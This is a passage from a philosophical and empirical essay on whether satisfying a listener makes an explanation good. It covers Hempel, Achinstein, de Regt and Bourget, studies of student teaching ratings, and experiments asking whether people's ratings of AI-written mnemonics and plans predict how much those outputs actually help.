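The feeling is also better evidence of understanding after someone has tried to use the explanation. Writing a summary after a delay, or trying to explain the seasons in Sydney, shows a reader whether she gets stuck. Without such an attempt, she has little to judge by except how easy the text was to follow.

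None of this helps much if someone else has deliberately produced the feeling of understanding. A writer may have learned to sound clear about subjects he does not know.

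## Is satisfying the listener part of what makes an explanation good?

On the evidential view, the satisfaction an explanation gives matters only as a sign of understanding, just as a fuel gauge reading matters to a driver only because it depends on how much fuel she has left. On the constitutive view, satisfaction also matters for its own sake, much as the taste of a dinner matters in addition to its nourishment. Experiments on how well satisfaction tracks understanding can't decide between these views, because even a perfectly reliable feeling might matter only as a sign, and an unreliable one might still be worth having.

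There are at least four positions on this question. Hempel held that satisfaction is irrelevant to the quality of a scientific explanation. Peter Achinstein and Henk de Regt think that quality depends on what the audience comes to know or can do, not on how the audience feels. David Bourget argues that understanding has a conscious side, so someone who could use an explanation in every way might still not fully understand it. Finally, satisfaction may be a second good alongside understanding.

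### Hempel's comparison with proof

Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science*, grants that in ordinary speech, explaining something to a person means making them understand it. Whether an account does so depends on the person's beliefs, intelligence and standards. The word "proof" has a similar use. A beginner in geometry may be satisfied by an argument that a mathematician wouldn't count as a proof, and may not understand the mathematician's own proof. Mathematicians nevertheless need a concept of proof that doesn't refer to any person. Hempel thinks that science needs a similar concept of explanation, because the evidence for its laws doesn't depend on who tests them.

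*Hempel on scientific understanding* (Hu, 2021) lists Hempel's four conditions for a good scientific explanation, none of which refers to a listener. The explanation must be a valid deduction or a strong inductive argument, use general laws, be testable, and contain only true statements.

Hempel mainly argues against the idea that explaining means reducing the strange to the familiar. The physicist Percy Bridgman had written that an explanation does this "so that our curiosity rests", and that what satisfies one man will not satisfy another. Hempel replies that a good explanation often reduces the familiar to the strange. The dark night sky is familiar, but in 1826 the astronomer Heinrich Olbers argued that if the universe were static and had stars everywhere, the whole sky would be enormously bright. Hempel's explanation is that the universe is expanding, which weakens the light from distant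 stars. Cosmologists now give more weight to the finite age of the universe, but that is no more familiar than expansion.

An account can also satisfy people without explaining anything. Some believers in telepathy said that human minds are joined by a common subconscious, as islands are joined under the sea. The image may make telepathy feel intelligible, but it gives no reason to expect telepathy and no clue about when it would happen. In such cases, Hempel writes, "familiarity breeds content, but no insight". Gravity is as invisible as the "vital forces" some biologists used to invoke, but Newton's laws specify how strongly gravity will pull on a planet and how the planet will move.

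Hempel doesn't deny that listeners matter in practice. He mentions a man who was puzzled that his house got cold whenever he watched television in winter. The set stood under the thermostat and warmed it, which shut off the heating. Someone who doesn't know how thermostats work might be as satisfied with this answer as someone who does. But the position of the set explains the cold only because of how thermostats work, whether or not the listener understands them.

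Hempel also says repeatedly that explanation aims at understanding. Trout thought this was inconsistent, because understanding varies from person to person and Hempel held that the quality of an explanation does not. Hu suggests a way to reconcile the two claims, though he concedes that Hempel never states it. On this reading, a good explanation would give understanding to *ideal* scientists, who are puzzled by the phenomenon, can tell whether each statement is true, and can follow the argument and apply its laws elsewhere. The quality of an explanation then does depend on an audience, but only on one with these abilities.

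The best-known objection to Hempel relies on people's sense of what explains what. We can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the Sun, but we can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length and the same angle. Both deductions seem to meet Hempel's conditions, but most people feel that only the first explains anything. Hempel, discussing a similar example with a pendulum, attributed such feelings to people's familiarity with causal explanations. That seems hasty, because the feeling corresponds to a real difference. A taller pole would cast a longer shadow, but stretching the shadow with a second lamp would not make the pole taller. An objectivist can accept this by adding a condition about what depends on what. People's dissatisfaction would then have helped philosophers find a flaw in the theory, which is the role the evidential view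 gives it.

### Explaining as an act

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), Achinstein holds that a speaker performs the act of explaining when she says something with the intention of making a question understandable, by getting her audience to know a correct answer to it. The same words may or may not be an explanation, depending on the speaker's intention. A doctor who says that Bill ate spoiled meat may be explaining Bill's stomach ache, while Bill's sister may use the same words to scold him.

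On this account, an explanation can be good for one audience and bad for another, because audiences differ in what they already know and what they are asking. "Bill ate spoiled meat" may be all that Bill needs, but a microbiologist would want to know which bacteria were in the meat. In both cases the answer has to be correct and the audience has to come to know it, but the audience doesn't have to be satisfied with it.

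De Regt makes the quality of an explanation depend on skill. According to Hu, he distinguishes the *feeling* of understanding from understanding a *theory* (being able to use it) and understanding a *phenomenon* (having an adequate explanation of it). He argues that nobody can understand a phenomenon without being able to use the theory that explains it. He calls a theory *intelligible* to a group of scientists if its features make it easy for them to use. In 2005, he and the philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks proposed testing this by whether the scientists can recognise typical consequences of the theory without an exact calculation. For example, someone who pictures a gas as a crowd of moving particles can see that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure, because faster particles hit the walls harder and more often.

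Intelligibility in this sense varies with training. Hempel quotes Lord Kelvin, who said he could understand a thing only if he could make a mechanical model of it. But when the physicist Pierre Duhem found a book on electricity by Oliver Lodge full of cords, pulleys and pumps, he complained that he had expected the abode of reason and found himself in a factory. He had to work hard just to understand the machinery.

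One of these models compares an electric current to water in a pipe. Doubling the length of a pipe halves the flow of water if the pressure stays the same, and doubling the length of a wire halves the current if the voltage stays the same. But doubling the radius of the pipe multiplies the flow by 16, while doubling the radius of the wire multiplies the current by only 4. Someone who is comfortable with pipes may feel equally confident about the effects of length and width in a wire. If intelligibility is a skill, though, she has gained that skill from the model only for length.

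### "Now I can go on"

Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on understanding support the emphasis on ability. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he imagines one person writing down the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another tries to work out the rule. Suddenly the second person says, "Now I can go on." She may have thought of the formula *n*² + *n* − 1, or noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10. Or she may simply feel that the series is easy and write 41.

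Wittgenstein denies that understanding a number series consists in having an experience, such as the formula coming to mind. The formula might occur to someone who can't use it, and someone else might continue the series correctly without any special experience. He thinks it would be misleading to call "Now I can go on" a description of a mental state. It is more like a signal, and we judge whether the speaker was right to give it by what she does next.

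Wittgenstein's argument is about what understanding *is*, so someone can accept all of it and still think the listener's satisfaction is valuable in addition to understanding. The argument is a bigger problem for the idea that conscious experience is an essential part of understanding.

### Bourget on grasping

In *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, Bourget (2015) defends a version of that idea. His first example is Jane, who has smoked for fifteen years and is fully informed about the dangers. She quits when a colleague who also smokes develops lung cancer. She has learned nothing new about her own risk, but according to Bourget, she now *grasps* what she already believed. Similarly, many people know that the Sun's volume is about 1.3 million times the Earth's, but grasp this better once they picture a basketball next to an apple seed.

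On the inferential theory of grasping, to grasp a claim is to be able to draw the right conclusions from it and act on them. Bourget argues against this theory and prefers the phenomenal theory, on which grasping is a matter of conscious experience.

One problem with the theory is that it has no good way to measure how well someone grasps a claim. If we use the share of the claim's consequences that the person can infer, the result is always zero, because every claim has infinitely many consequences and a human brain can infer only finitely many. Nobody would then grasp anything. If we instead count what the person could infer if they were perfectly rational, the share is always 100 percent, and everyone would fully grasp every claim they can think of.

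The other argument is that people can have the right abilities and still not grasp a claim. Bourget knows that the Sun's volume is about 1.412 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres. He can infer from this that the Sun is bigger than his house, but he doesn't feel that he grasps how big it is. If the exponent he had in mind were 19, nothing else going through his mind would be different. He also quotes Knut Nordby, who saw no colours and wrote that his thorough knowledge of the physics and physiology of colour could not help him understand its true nature.

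Examiners can answer the argument about measurement by deciding which questions matter and testing a sample of them, so they don't need the share of *all* consequences. Bourget could fairly ask what makes those the right questions, but that may simply depend on what the explanation is for. In the Sun example, people who have pictured the basketball and the seed may have gained an ability too. They could probably tell at a glance which of two drawings was to scale, much as de Regt and Dieks's scientists recognise consequences without calculating. Nordby's case is harder to treat this way, because he says he lacks an understanding of what colours are like.

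Even if Bourget is right, it doesn't follow that a good explanation has to satisfy anyone. Consciously grasping something is different from being satisfied by it, and what Jane grasped probably frightened her. Bourget says people can also grasp false claims, so the phenomenal theory gives no reason to think that grasping a false explanation vividly makes it good.

### Curiosity and grief

Bridgman's remark about curiosity suggests a more modest position, that satisfying the listener and producing understanding are separate aims of an explanation. Liquin and Lombrozo, in *Explanation-Seeking Curiosity in Childhood*, define the curiosity that makes children ask for explanations as an "affective drive state", meaning a state that involves feeling and moves them to act. If curiosity is a kind of want, satisfying it does a child some good, whatever else she gains from the answer.

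The view that satisfying the listener is part of what makes an explanation good is best supported by cases where the listener has little practical use for the explanation. Suppose a man collapses and dies, and his widow asks the doctor why. The doctor says that a clot blocked an artery to the heart. The widow will never treat a patient, and nobody will test whether she can apply the explanation to new cases. Yet it clearly matters that she gets an answer and can stop going over the question at night.

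Someone who thinks that only ability matters can reply that the widow does use the explanation. With it, she can answer her children's questions and work out that her argument with her husband that morning probably didn't kill him. But suppose two doctors give her equally correct explanations that teach her exactly the same things, and only one leaves her at peace. It seems odd to say that the two doctors explained his death equally well.

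Hempel could reply that one doctor was kinder but her explanation was no better, just as beautiful handwriting does not improve a proof. This is partly a disagreement about the word "good". The widow's peace of mind is irrelevant if we are judging a set of statements, as Hempel does. Achinstein judges an act, so it is natural to ask what the act did for the widow, although he counts only what she comes to know.

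According to Mckilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, consciousness might still seem mysterious even after scientists have a theory of it. For Hempel, such a theory could be as good as any other. If satisfaction is a separate good, people would still lack something they want, but their dissatisfaction would not be evidence against the theory.

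### What the feeling is for

According to the book review *Explanation and Cognition*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that explanation is to theory formation as orgasm is to reproduction. She divides the experience of explanation into a "hmm", the curiosity that starts the search, and an "aha", the pleasure of finding an answer. *The development of children's causal explanations* mentions the possibility that the drive to explain evolved because it generally helps people learn. On this account, people look for explanations partly because finding them feels good, and they end up with better theories. The feeling can also occur without a better theory, just as orgasm can occur without reproduction.

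Gopnik thinks the feeling is especially important in children, who revise their theories of the world much as scientists do. Cognition and Culture's *Explanations as orgasms* doubts that children are little scientists, but agrees that researchers have neglected these feelings.

In Gopnik's comparison, the feeling is a means to better theories. That alone doesn't favour the evidential view, because what a feeling evolved to do doesn't determine what it is worth. Couples who use contraception aren't making a mistake about what sex is for, and someone who enjoys an "aha" for its own sake needn't be making one either. We can't learn from biology whether that enjoyment also makes the *explanation* better.

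Much as Ylikoski did, Nguyen proposes in *The seductions of clarity* that people use the feeling of understanding to decide when to stop inquiring, and he considers this a reasonable shortcut. Trout's advice to ignore the feeling may suit science, which can take generations to get something right, but it doesn't suit someone who has to decide how to vote.

The shortcut makes people vulnerable. When we understand something, we can easily sort new cases, see connections and explain events. Someone who wants to mislead us can therefore offer a system that makes all of this *feel* easy. He has an advantage over an honest teacher because his system doesn't have to be true, so he can concentrate on how it feels. A conspiracy theory, for example, can explain every disagreement as part of the plot. One believer in a flat Earth told CNN that the universe now felt "more manageable". Believers in such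 a system may never get the feedback that would correct them, especially about morality or politics. Nie (2024) argues in *The dark side of clarity* that an experience of clarity can sometimes even compel people to believe something.

If Nguyen is right, being satisfied with a bad explanation stops people from looking for a better one. Satisfaction helps when the explanation is good, since a pupil who is dissatisfied with the Earth's tilt as an explanation of the seasons may go back to explaining them by the Earth's distance from the Sun.

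### Three test cases

Three imaginary cases show how the positions differ. In the first, a pill gives people only the feeling of having understood something. In the second, a student can apply a proof everywhere but finds it opaque. In the third, a false story satisfies everyone forever. The table shows what each position implies about these cases.

| Position | The pill | The opaque proof | The false story |
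|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction is irrelevant (Hempel) | It explains nothing. | The proof lacks nothing. | It is bad because it is false. |
| What the audience knows or can do (Achinstein, de Regt) | People learn nothing from it. | The student lacks nothing if she really can do everything. | Achinstein rejects it, but people may be able to use it. |
| Conscious grasp (Bourget) | It gives people nothing to grasp. | The student has not fully understood. | People may grasp it, but that doesn't make it true. |
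| Satisfaction as a second good | It supplies satisfaction without understanding. | The student lacks something worth having. | It supplies satisfaction without understanding. |

The pill casts doubt on the premise that satisfaction improves an explanation wherever it comes from. A pill isn't an explanation, since it doesn't answer any question, but people could take it while reading the circular explanation of the curse of knowledge and come away delighted. If the source of satisfaction doesn't matter, the pill has improved the explanation. It is more plausible that the explanation is as bad as before and the pill only made its readers feel good. A defender of satisfaction as a second good therefore has to add that the satisfaction must come from the explanation itself.

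The pill is a problem for Bourget only if the conscious side of understanding is just an "aha" feeling. He can reply that grasping something means having that thing in mind, as when we picture the basketball and the seed, and that the pill doesn't bring anything to mind.

An opaque proof casts doubt on the premise that understanding consists entirely of having the right abilities. Suppose a student learns to prove that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. The proof assumes that this holds for some *n*, adds the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, and gets *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which is (*n* + 1)². She can adapt the method to even numbers and find the mistake in a faulty version, but has no idea why the answer should be a square. Then a friend draws a square of dots, *n* on each side, and adds a border of 2*n* + 1 dots along two adjacent sides, which makes the next larger square.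 The student says she now sees why the sum is a square.

Someone who equates understanding with ability can reply that she learned to do something new from the drawing. For instance, it suggests what to try with cubes, adding a layer to three faces, so she couldn't do everything before. If we insist that she could, her complaint that the proof is opaque seems to be just a mood, and Wittgenstein would presumably tell her that she understood it all along. Bourget can reply that something still changed when she saw the drawing, but he admits that the role of experience is less clear with proofs than with colours.

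For Hempel, the algebra was a complete proof without the drawing of dots. He would have more trouble explaining why mathematicians often look for new proofs of theorems they have already proved, though he could say they want shorter or more general ones. Treating satisfaction as a second good explains the student's reaction more simply, because it gives her a reason to want the drawing even if it never raises her marks.

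For the false story, imagine islanders in the far north of a planet that, unlike Earth, is closest to its sun in the northern summer. They believe this is why summer is hot, but nearly all the heat is due to the tilt of the planet's axis. They never travel south or ask about the length of the days, and every summer arrives when they expect it.

This case threatens the idea that satisfaction is good whether or not the explanation is true. If that idea is right, the islanders have as much of that good as anyone could want. A defender can accept this and say the story is good in one respect and bad in a more important one. Or she can deny that such satisfaction counts, because the islanders wanted to know why summer comes, and they still don't know. If they learned the truth, they would hardly say the old story had given them everything they wanted.

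The case is also a problem for the idea that understanding is an ability, because the islanders' story never fails them in practice. But "what if" questions can be about situations that never arise. If asked about a planet with an upright axis, the islanders would wrongly expect summers as hot as ever. The case is a bigger problem for De Regt than for Achinstein, because De Regt makes understanding depend on skill in using a theory, and people can become skilled at using a false one. He accepts that scientists sometimes gain understanding from theories that aren't true. Hempel requires an explanation to be true, so the story fails his test. Someone might object that he is insisting on a difference nobody will ever notice, but he can reply that this is what it means for the quality of an explanation to be objective.

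### Earned satisfaction

All three cases are easier to handle if we separate two goals that sound alike. One is for listeners to understand the explanation and also be satisfied. The other is for them to be satisfied *because* they have understood it, which we can call *earned* satisfaction.

Earned satisfaction still requires truth. An explanation that gets the cause of the seasons wrong can't give a listener the satisfaction of having understood them, because it doesn't let her understand them. Small simplifications are acceptable even when they are strictly false. A teacher may draw the Earth's orbit as a circle, for example, because the tilt of its axis would cause seasons on a circular orbit too.

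The made-up example in the table below scores four explanations from 0 to 10 for understanding and for satisfaction, then adds the two scores in three ways. In the last column, satisfaction counts only up to the understanding score.

| Explanation | Understanding | Satisfaction | Understanding only | With all satisfaction | With earned satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and satisfying | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
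| Correct but opaque | 8 | 3 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Circular, with a mention of the brain | 2 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| False but satisfying | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Counting only earned satisfaction avoids ranking the circular explanation above the correct but opaque one, which would happen if all satisfaction counted. It also leaves a reason to draw the dots, which would be missing if only understanding counted, because the two correct explanations would then be equally good. The rule is crude, though, because a student may fully understand a proof and be pleased only by the colour of the diagram. A teacher could test whether the colour is responsible by showing another group the same proof in black and white.

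Even if satisfaction counts only when people understand, it can give explainers a reason to prefer one explanation when either would produce understanding. The choice might be between the algebra and the dots, or between two ways of talking to a widow. This answers the objection that earned satisfaction is redundant because explainers might as well aim at understanding alone.

One could also object that the goal is too strict, since a comforting falsehood might do the widow more good than the truth. Perhaps a doctor should sometimes tell her one out of kindness, but it still wouldn't be a good explanation of her husband's death.

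Listeners usually can't tell whether their own satisfaction is earned. The islanders feel just as satisfied as people who know about the tilt, so both groups would give the same rating. Someone who holds this form of the constitutive view therefore needs to test what listeners can do just as much as someone who holds the evidential view does.

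## Do students' ratings pick out the teachers they learn most from?

Some universities asked students to rate their teachers as early as the 1920s, and nearly every college in North America does so now, according to *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017). Students usually fill in the form near the end of a course, before they know their final grade, and administrators use the average ratings when they decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss. Ratings can identify the best teachers only if teachers whose students learn more get higher ratings.

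### The Dr. Fox lecture

In 1973, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor to lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about. They called him Dr. Fox and invented an impressive biography for him. According to Armstrong (1980), he spoke to three audiences totalling 55 people, including psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. His lecture consisted of double talk, false logic, contradictions and irrelevant jokes. In a questionnaire afterwards, the listeners described it as clear and stimulating, and none had realised that it was nonsense.

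Knight's *The Dr. Fox Effect* summarises the researchers' hypothesis that an impressive enough lecture can make even experienced students feel satisfied that they have learned, even though the content is meaningless. The experiment was a weak test of this. No comparison group heard a real expert, so we don't know whether the audience would have rated one higher. Listeners can also find a talk clear and stimulating without believing that they learned much from it. Peer and Babad's *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* repeated the study with the original video and rejected the claim that Dr. Fox had seduced his listeners into thinking they had learned something significant.

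Ware and Williams ran a better experiment in 1975. They varied how expressive a lecture was and how much of the material it covered, then asked 207 students to rate it and take a 26-question test. Students scored higher after lectures with more content and after more expressive ones, according to the abstract, which Discover reprints. They also rated expressive lectures higher, so when two lectures covered the same material, students gave the higher rating to the one they learned more from.

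In a different comparison, students gave higher ratings to lectures with more content only when the lecturer was inexpressive. They rated a lively lecturer who left out much of the material about as highly as one who covered it, so the ratings would give a university little basis for choosing between them.

### Many sections, one exam

Researchers study ratings in large, real courses with many *sections*, which are groups of students who have different teachers but follow the same syllabus and take the same final exam. They average the ratings and the exam scores in each section, then calculate the correlation between the two averages across sections. They use averages because students who are doing well may like their teacher more for that reason, which doesn't show that she teaches better than the others.

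Ideally, students are assigned to sections at random. This is rarely possible, and a popular teacher may attract stronger students who would have done well with anyone. Some researchers therefore adjust exam scores for students' earlier grades or test results.

Peter Cohen combined 41 such studies, covering 68 courses, in *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement* (1981). The average correlation with exam scores was 0.43 for ratings of the instructor and 0.47 for ratings of the course. If section averages follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.43 means the higher-rated of two sections would also have the higher exam average about 64 percent of the time. Cohen concluded that students do "a pretty good job" of distinguishing among teachers, and reviewers and guides for new professors repeated this for more than thirty years.

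Uttl and colleagues went back to the original studies and found that many were tiny. More than a third had ten sections or fewer, but Cohen had given each study equal weight. Correlations from so few sections are erratic. Two 1953 studies of introductory psychology, both by Bendig and both with five sections, had correlations of 0.90 and −0.80.

A correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant in a study of five sections, but only about 0.36 in a study of 30. If researchers and journals mainly publish significant results, and more readily believe positive ones, the published small studies will exaggerate the relationship. Consistent with this, larger studies had smaller correlations. The largest study Uttl and colleagues found covered 190 sections of a microeconomics course and had a correlation of 0.04.

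The table shows how much the estimates depend on small studies. Besides Cohen's data, Uttl and colleagues re-analysed Feldman's 1989 review of more specific ratings and assembled a new collection of 97 studies. The last column estimates the correlation expected in an extremely large study, based on how the correlations vary with study size.

| Ratings | Average correlation | Studies with 30 or more sections | Corrected for small studies |
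|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor overall (Cohen) | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Course overall (Cohen) | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Preparation and organisation (Feldman) | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Clarity (Feldman) | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Instructor, all 97 studies | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Instructor, 34 studies that adjusted for ability | 0.16 | 0.08 | −0.06 |

Ratings of clarity are the closest to felt understanding, and they looked like one of the best signs of learning until Uttl and colleagues accounted for the size of the studies.

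They conclude that ratings and learning are not related, which is slightly stronger than their results justify. Across all 97 studies, the 95 percent confidence interval of the corrected correlation runs from 0.03 to 0.21, so there seems to be a weak relationship. It may exist only because more able students end up with higher-rated teachers, since it disappears in the studies that adjusted for ability. But the interval for those studies runs from −0.17 to 0.07, so a very weak positive relationship is still possible.

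### Results in later courses

A final exam can't show whether students will still be able to use the material a year later. Two groups of economists tested this at universities that assign students to teachers at random.

*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used the records of 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy. Calculus professors there use the same syllabus and exam, and they divide the marking by question, so none of them can be lenient to their own students. Every student must then take courses that build on calculus, such as Calculus II and aeronautics, even humanities majors. Carrell and West could therefore measure each professor's effect on calculus results and, separately, on the same students' results in the later courses.

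Students whose professor was one SD better than average at raising calculus results scored about 0.05 SD higher in calculus, and the effect on later results was about the same size. But the professors who raised calculus results most were generally not the ones who raised later results most. The next table shows how much each effect differed for professors rated one point higher, in SDs of the professors' effects.

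| What students rated | Effect on calculus results | Effect on later results |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, well-organised instruction | +0.51 | −0.46 |
| Instructor's knowledge of the material | +0.56 | −0.44 |
| Amount learned in the course | +0.59 | −0.47 |
| Instructor's effectiveness in helping them learn | +0.54 | −0.45 |

So the students were partly right about how much they had learned. They gave higher ratings to professors who raised their calculus scores, but those professors tended to leave them worse prepared for later courses. Carrell and West ranked the professors by students' ratings of their effectiveness. This ranking had a correlation of 0.36 with the ranking by calculus results and −0.31 with the ranking by later results. The professor whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-best ratings.

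These differences between professors make little difference to any one student. One SD between professors corresponds to 0.05 SD in a student's results, so an extra rating point is associated with a gain of roughly 0.03 SD in calculus and a loss of roughly 0.02 SD later. The negative relationship may also be weaker outside calculus. In the abstract of a 2008 version of the paper, Carrell and West say only that ratings were "poor predictors" of later results across all subjects.

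Carrell and West can only speculate about the cause. Professors see the exam in advance, and the less experienced ones may keep closely to what it will test, while others spend time on ideas that help students later. This would explain why professors with more than three years' experience raised calculus scores less than their colleagues did, but raised scores in later courses more. The later courses would then work somewhat like a transfer test. Another possibility, less flattering to the experienced professors, is that students who were disappointed with their calculus grade worked harder afterwards.

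*Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2011) studies students who entered Bocconi University in Milan in 1998. The university assigned them at random to a class for each compulsory course, and all the classes in a degree programme took the same exam. The paper measures each teacher's effectiveness by the students' grades in later courses. The gap between the best and the worst teacher was about 0.23 standard deviations, worth an estimated 14 euros a month in the students' first jobs.

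At Bocconi, as at the Air Force Academy, more effective teachers got lower ratings. Teachers whose students did well in the teachers' own exams got higher ratings. This result is harder to interpret than the Academy's because Bocconi teachers marked their own students' papers. Some may have given high grades and received high ratings because they marked leniently, though a coordinator checked for large discrepancies between classes.

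Braga and colleagues think that good teachers make students work hard and that students, especially weaker ones, give them lower ratings for it. If so, ratings should be more accurate in classes with many able students, who find the work less of a burden, and this is what the researchers found. The explanation also fits the Harvard physics experiment, where students felt they had learned less from the class that made them solve the problems themselves.

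Bocconi students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days. They filled in the forms before the lecture and were supposed to rate the whole course, so the weather probably affected their mood rather than the teaching. This is evidence that ratings partly reflect how students feel at the time, but not that students dislike effort.

The Learning Scientists' *Teaching Effectiveness vs. Teaching Evaluations* tells teachers not to worry about bad ratings, because their students might be better off in the next class. This is weak reassurance, since with a correlation of −0.31, the lower-rated of two professors would prepare students better for later courses only about 60 percent of the time.

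### In defence of ratings

One defense of ratings is that exams are an imperfect measure of teaching. A section's average score depends on much more than the teacher, including which students are in it and how well they get on. We can roughly calculate from Carrell and West's Air Force Academy estimates that even if ratings measured each calculus professor's effect perfectly, they would correlate at only about 0.2 with the exam averages of sections of 20 students. If other courses are similar, the corrected correlation of 0.12 in the 97 studies is better evidence for ratings than it seems. But this noise is unlikely to explain the negative relationship in the later courses, because it can weaken a positive relationship but probably wouldn't reverse it.

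Exams also don't measure how teachers affect students' interest in a subject. Carrell and West cite a study by Hoffmann and Oreopoulos in which students' opinion of a professor affected whether they dropped the course and whether they took more courses in the same subject. Students at the Academy can't make these choices, but elsewhere a popular calculus teacher may do more for her students' mathematics than a more rigorous colleague half of whose students give up the subject. The researchers at the Academy and Bocconi could not have detected this, because they measured later performance in compulsory courses.

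The strongest case for ratings is that they cover qualities that matter whether or not they raise anyone's marks. Rating forms often ask whether a teacher is fair, friendly, well organised and available to answer questions. Students can judge this well, and they have to spend months with the teacher. Someone who holds the constitutive view could add that boring or humiliating students makes a course worse, even if they learn just as much.

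This is a reason to collect ratings, but not to treat them as a measure of learning. ICE Blog's *#KeyLIMEpodcast 125*, a podcast for medical educators, suggests calling them "learner satisfaction" instead of "teacher evaluation". The new name would be more accurate, but would make little difference to teachers whose promotion still depended on the scores.

Ratings can also change how people teach. Pellizzari, one of the Bocconi researchers, claims that they may motivate bad teaching, according to WUTC (2014). Carrell and West warn that a teacher who wants a promotion could raise her scores by inflating grades or cutting academic content.

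## What do people's ratings of AI explanations measure?

Companies that develop AI models also rely on ratings. They often show people two answers to the same question, ask which is more helpful, and use the choices to compare models and train new ones. This makes sense only if people can tell which answer will help them. To test this, researchers have to both collect ratings and measure what people can do with the answers. Three recent experiments did both, using memory aids for vocabulary, step-by-step plans and feedback on maths mistakes.

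### Memory aids for vocabulary

A keyword mnemonic links a hard word to an easier one that sounds similar. For example, *benevolent* sounds like *benefit*, and a boss who gives her employees benefits is kind, which is what *benevolent* means. In *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"*, Balepur and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write mnemonics for words from the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam. They tested pairs of mnemonics on 45 students, who used a flashcard app over three months.

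The app showed a student a word, and she typed its meaning. If she was wrong, she saw one of the two mnemonics for that word, rated it from 1 to 5 and saw the word again later in the session. If she was right, she saw both mnemonics and chose the one she thought would help her learn best. The researchers could judge which mnemonic was better by its average rating, by the students' choices, or by how few attempts students needed to get the word right. The table shows how often these measures favoured the same mnemonic, leaving out ties.

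| Measures compared | Pairs of mnemonics | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Choices and ratings | 80 | 0.675 |
| Ratings and learning | 73 | 0.507 |
| Choices and learning | 59 | 0.407 |

Chance alone would give an agreement of about 0.5. Choices and ratings agreed more often than that, so students shared some standard for a good mnemonic, but it doesn't seem to have been how quickly they would learn from it. The lowest figure, 24 pairs out of 59, is only weak evidence that students tended to choose the worse mnemonic, because chance would produce a result that low about one time in ten.

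The researchers also checked whether individual students could predict their own learning. The correlation between ratings and attempts was −0.06. It would have been strongly negative if students could predict their learning, because they would have needed fewer attempts with the mnemonics they rated highly.

The measure of learning was crude, however. Only a few students used each mnemonic, and some students learn faster than others whichever mnemonic they use. These chance differences pull the agreement towards 0.5, so students' judgments may have been somewhat better than they look. The researchers also counted attempts within a single session, but people who use mnemonics to study for an exam want to remember the words for longer.

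Unlike an explanation, a mnemonic only has to make a meaning easy to recall, and a silly link may do that as well as a sensible one. The researchers did not want to ignore ratings altogether, partly because a mnemonic might help people learn even if it is bizarre or offensive.

### Step-by-step plans

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with plans for answering difficult questions. The questions were 150 maths problems and 150 trivia questions that require several facts. For instance, to find out where the first tsar was born, you first need to know who he was. For each question, a language model wrote two plans that listed what to work out but didn't give the answers. The four models used, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, are now old.

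The 126 participants could answer as many of the questions as they liked. For most of them, each question went as follows:

1. The participant read the question and both plans, and chose the plan she expected to help her answer more quickly and accurately. She could also call it a tie.
2. The computer gave her one of the plans at random, whichever she had chosen.
3. She followed the plan one step at a time, with a calculator for maths or a web search for trivia, and had three minutes to answer.
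4. The computer recorded whether her first answer was right and how long she took.

The researchers collected 5,584 comparisons between plans and 4,388 attempts to use one. Because the computer ignored participants' choices, the researchers could also see how well people did with plans they had rejected.

### Separating the plan from its user

One person can't test both plans for a question, because she knows the answer after using the first. So different people have to test them, and a plan may do well only because good problem-solvers happened to get it. Random assignment evens out differences in skill when groups are large, but each plan in this experiment had only eight or nine users on average.

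Balepur and colleagues dealt with this by using *item response theory*, which examiners use to estimate the difficulty of test questions and the skill of test-takers at the same time. In its standard form, the probability that a person answers correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)))

where θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with a particular plan, and γ is how sharply success depends on skill. When skill equals difficulty, the probability is 50 percent, and it rises as skill exceeds difficulty. A person's results on all her questions help to determine her skill, and the results of everyone who used a plan help to determine its difficulty.

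In the made-up example below, γ is 1. The table shows each person's chance of answering the same question correctly with each plan.

| | Plan A (difficulty 0.5) | Plan B (difficulty −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled user (skill 1) | 62% | 82% |
| Less skilled user (skill −1) | 18% | 38% |

Plan B is better for both users. But if the skilled user gets plan A and the less skilled one gets plan B, their results will tend to make plan A look better, since 62 percent is more than 38. Item response theory corrects for this by using the two users' results on other questions, which show that one of them is more skilled.

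The researchers extended the model to include speed, so that a plan also counted as more helpful if people of the same skill answered faster with it. They used only the times of correct answers, because someone who spends a long time on a wrong answer may be either confused or unusually persistent. They then compared how difficult each question was with each of the two plans. Because the question was the same, any difference had to come from the plans. Using simple averages of accuracy and time instead of the model led to the same conclusions.

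### Preferred plans and helpful plans

The plan that most people preferred was also the more helpful one for 52.0 percent of the maths problems and 55.7 percent of the trivia questions, counting each tie as half. With 150 questions of each kind, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so the true figures could be a little above 60 percent or no better than chance. These results are similar to those for readers judging which of two texts they understood better.

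Participants were about as fast and accurate with plans they had rejected as with plans they had chosen. This suggests that individuals weren't choosing the plans that worked best for them, even if different people need different plans.

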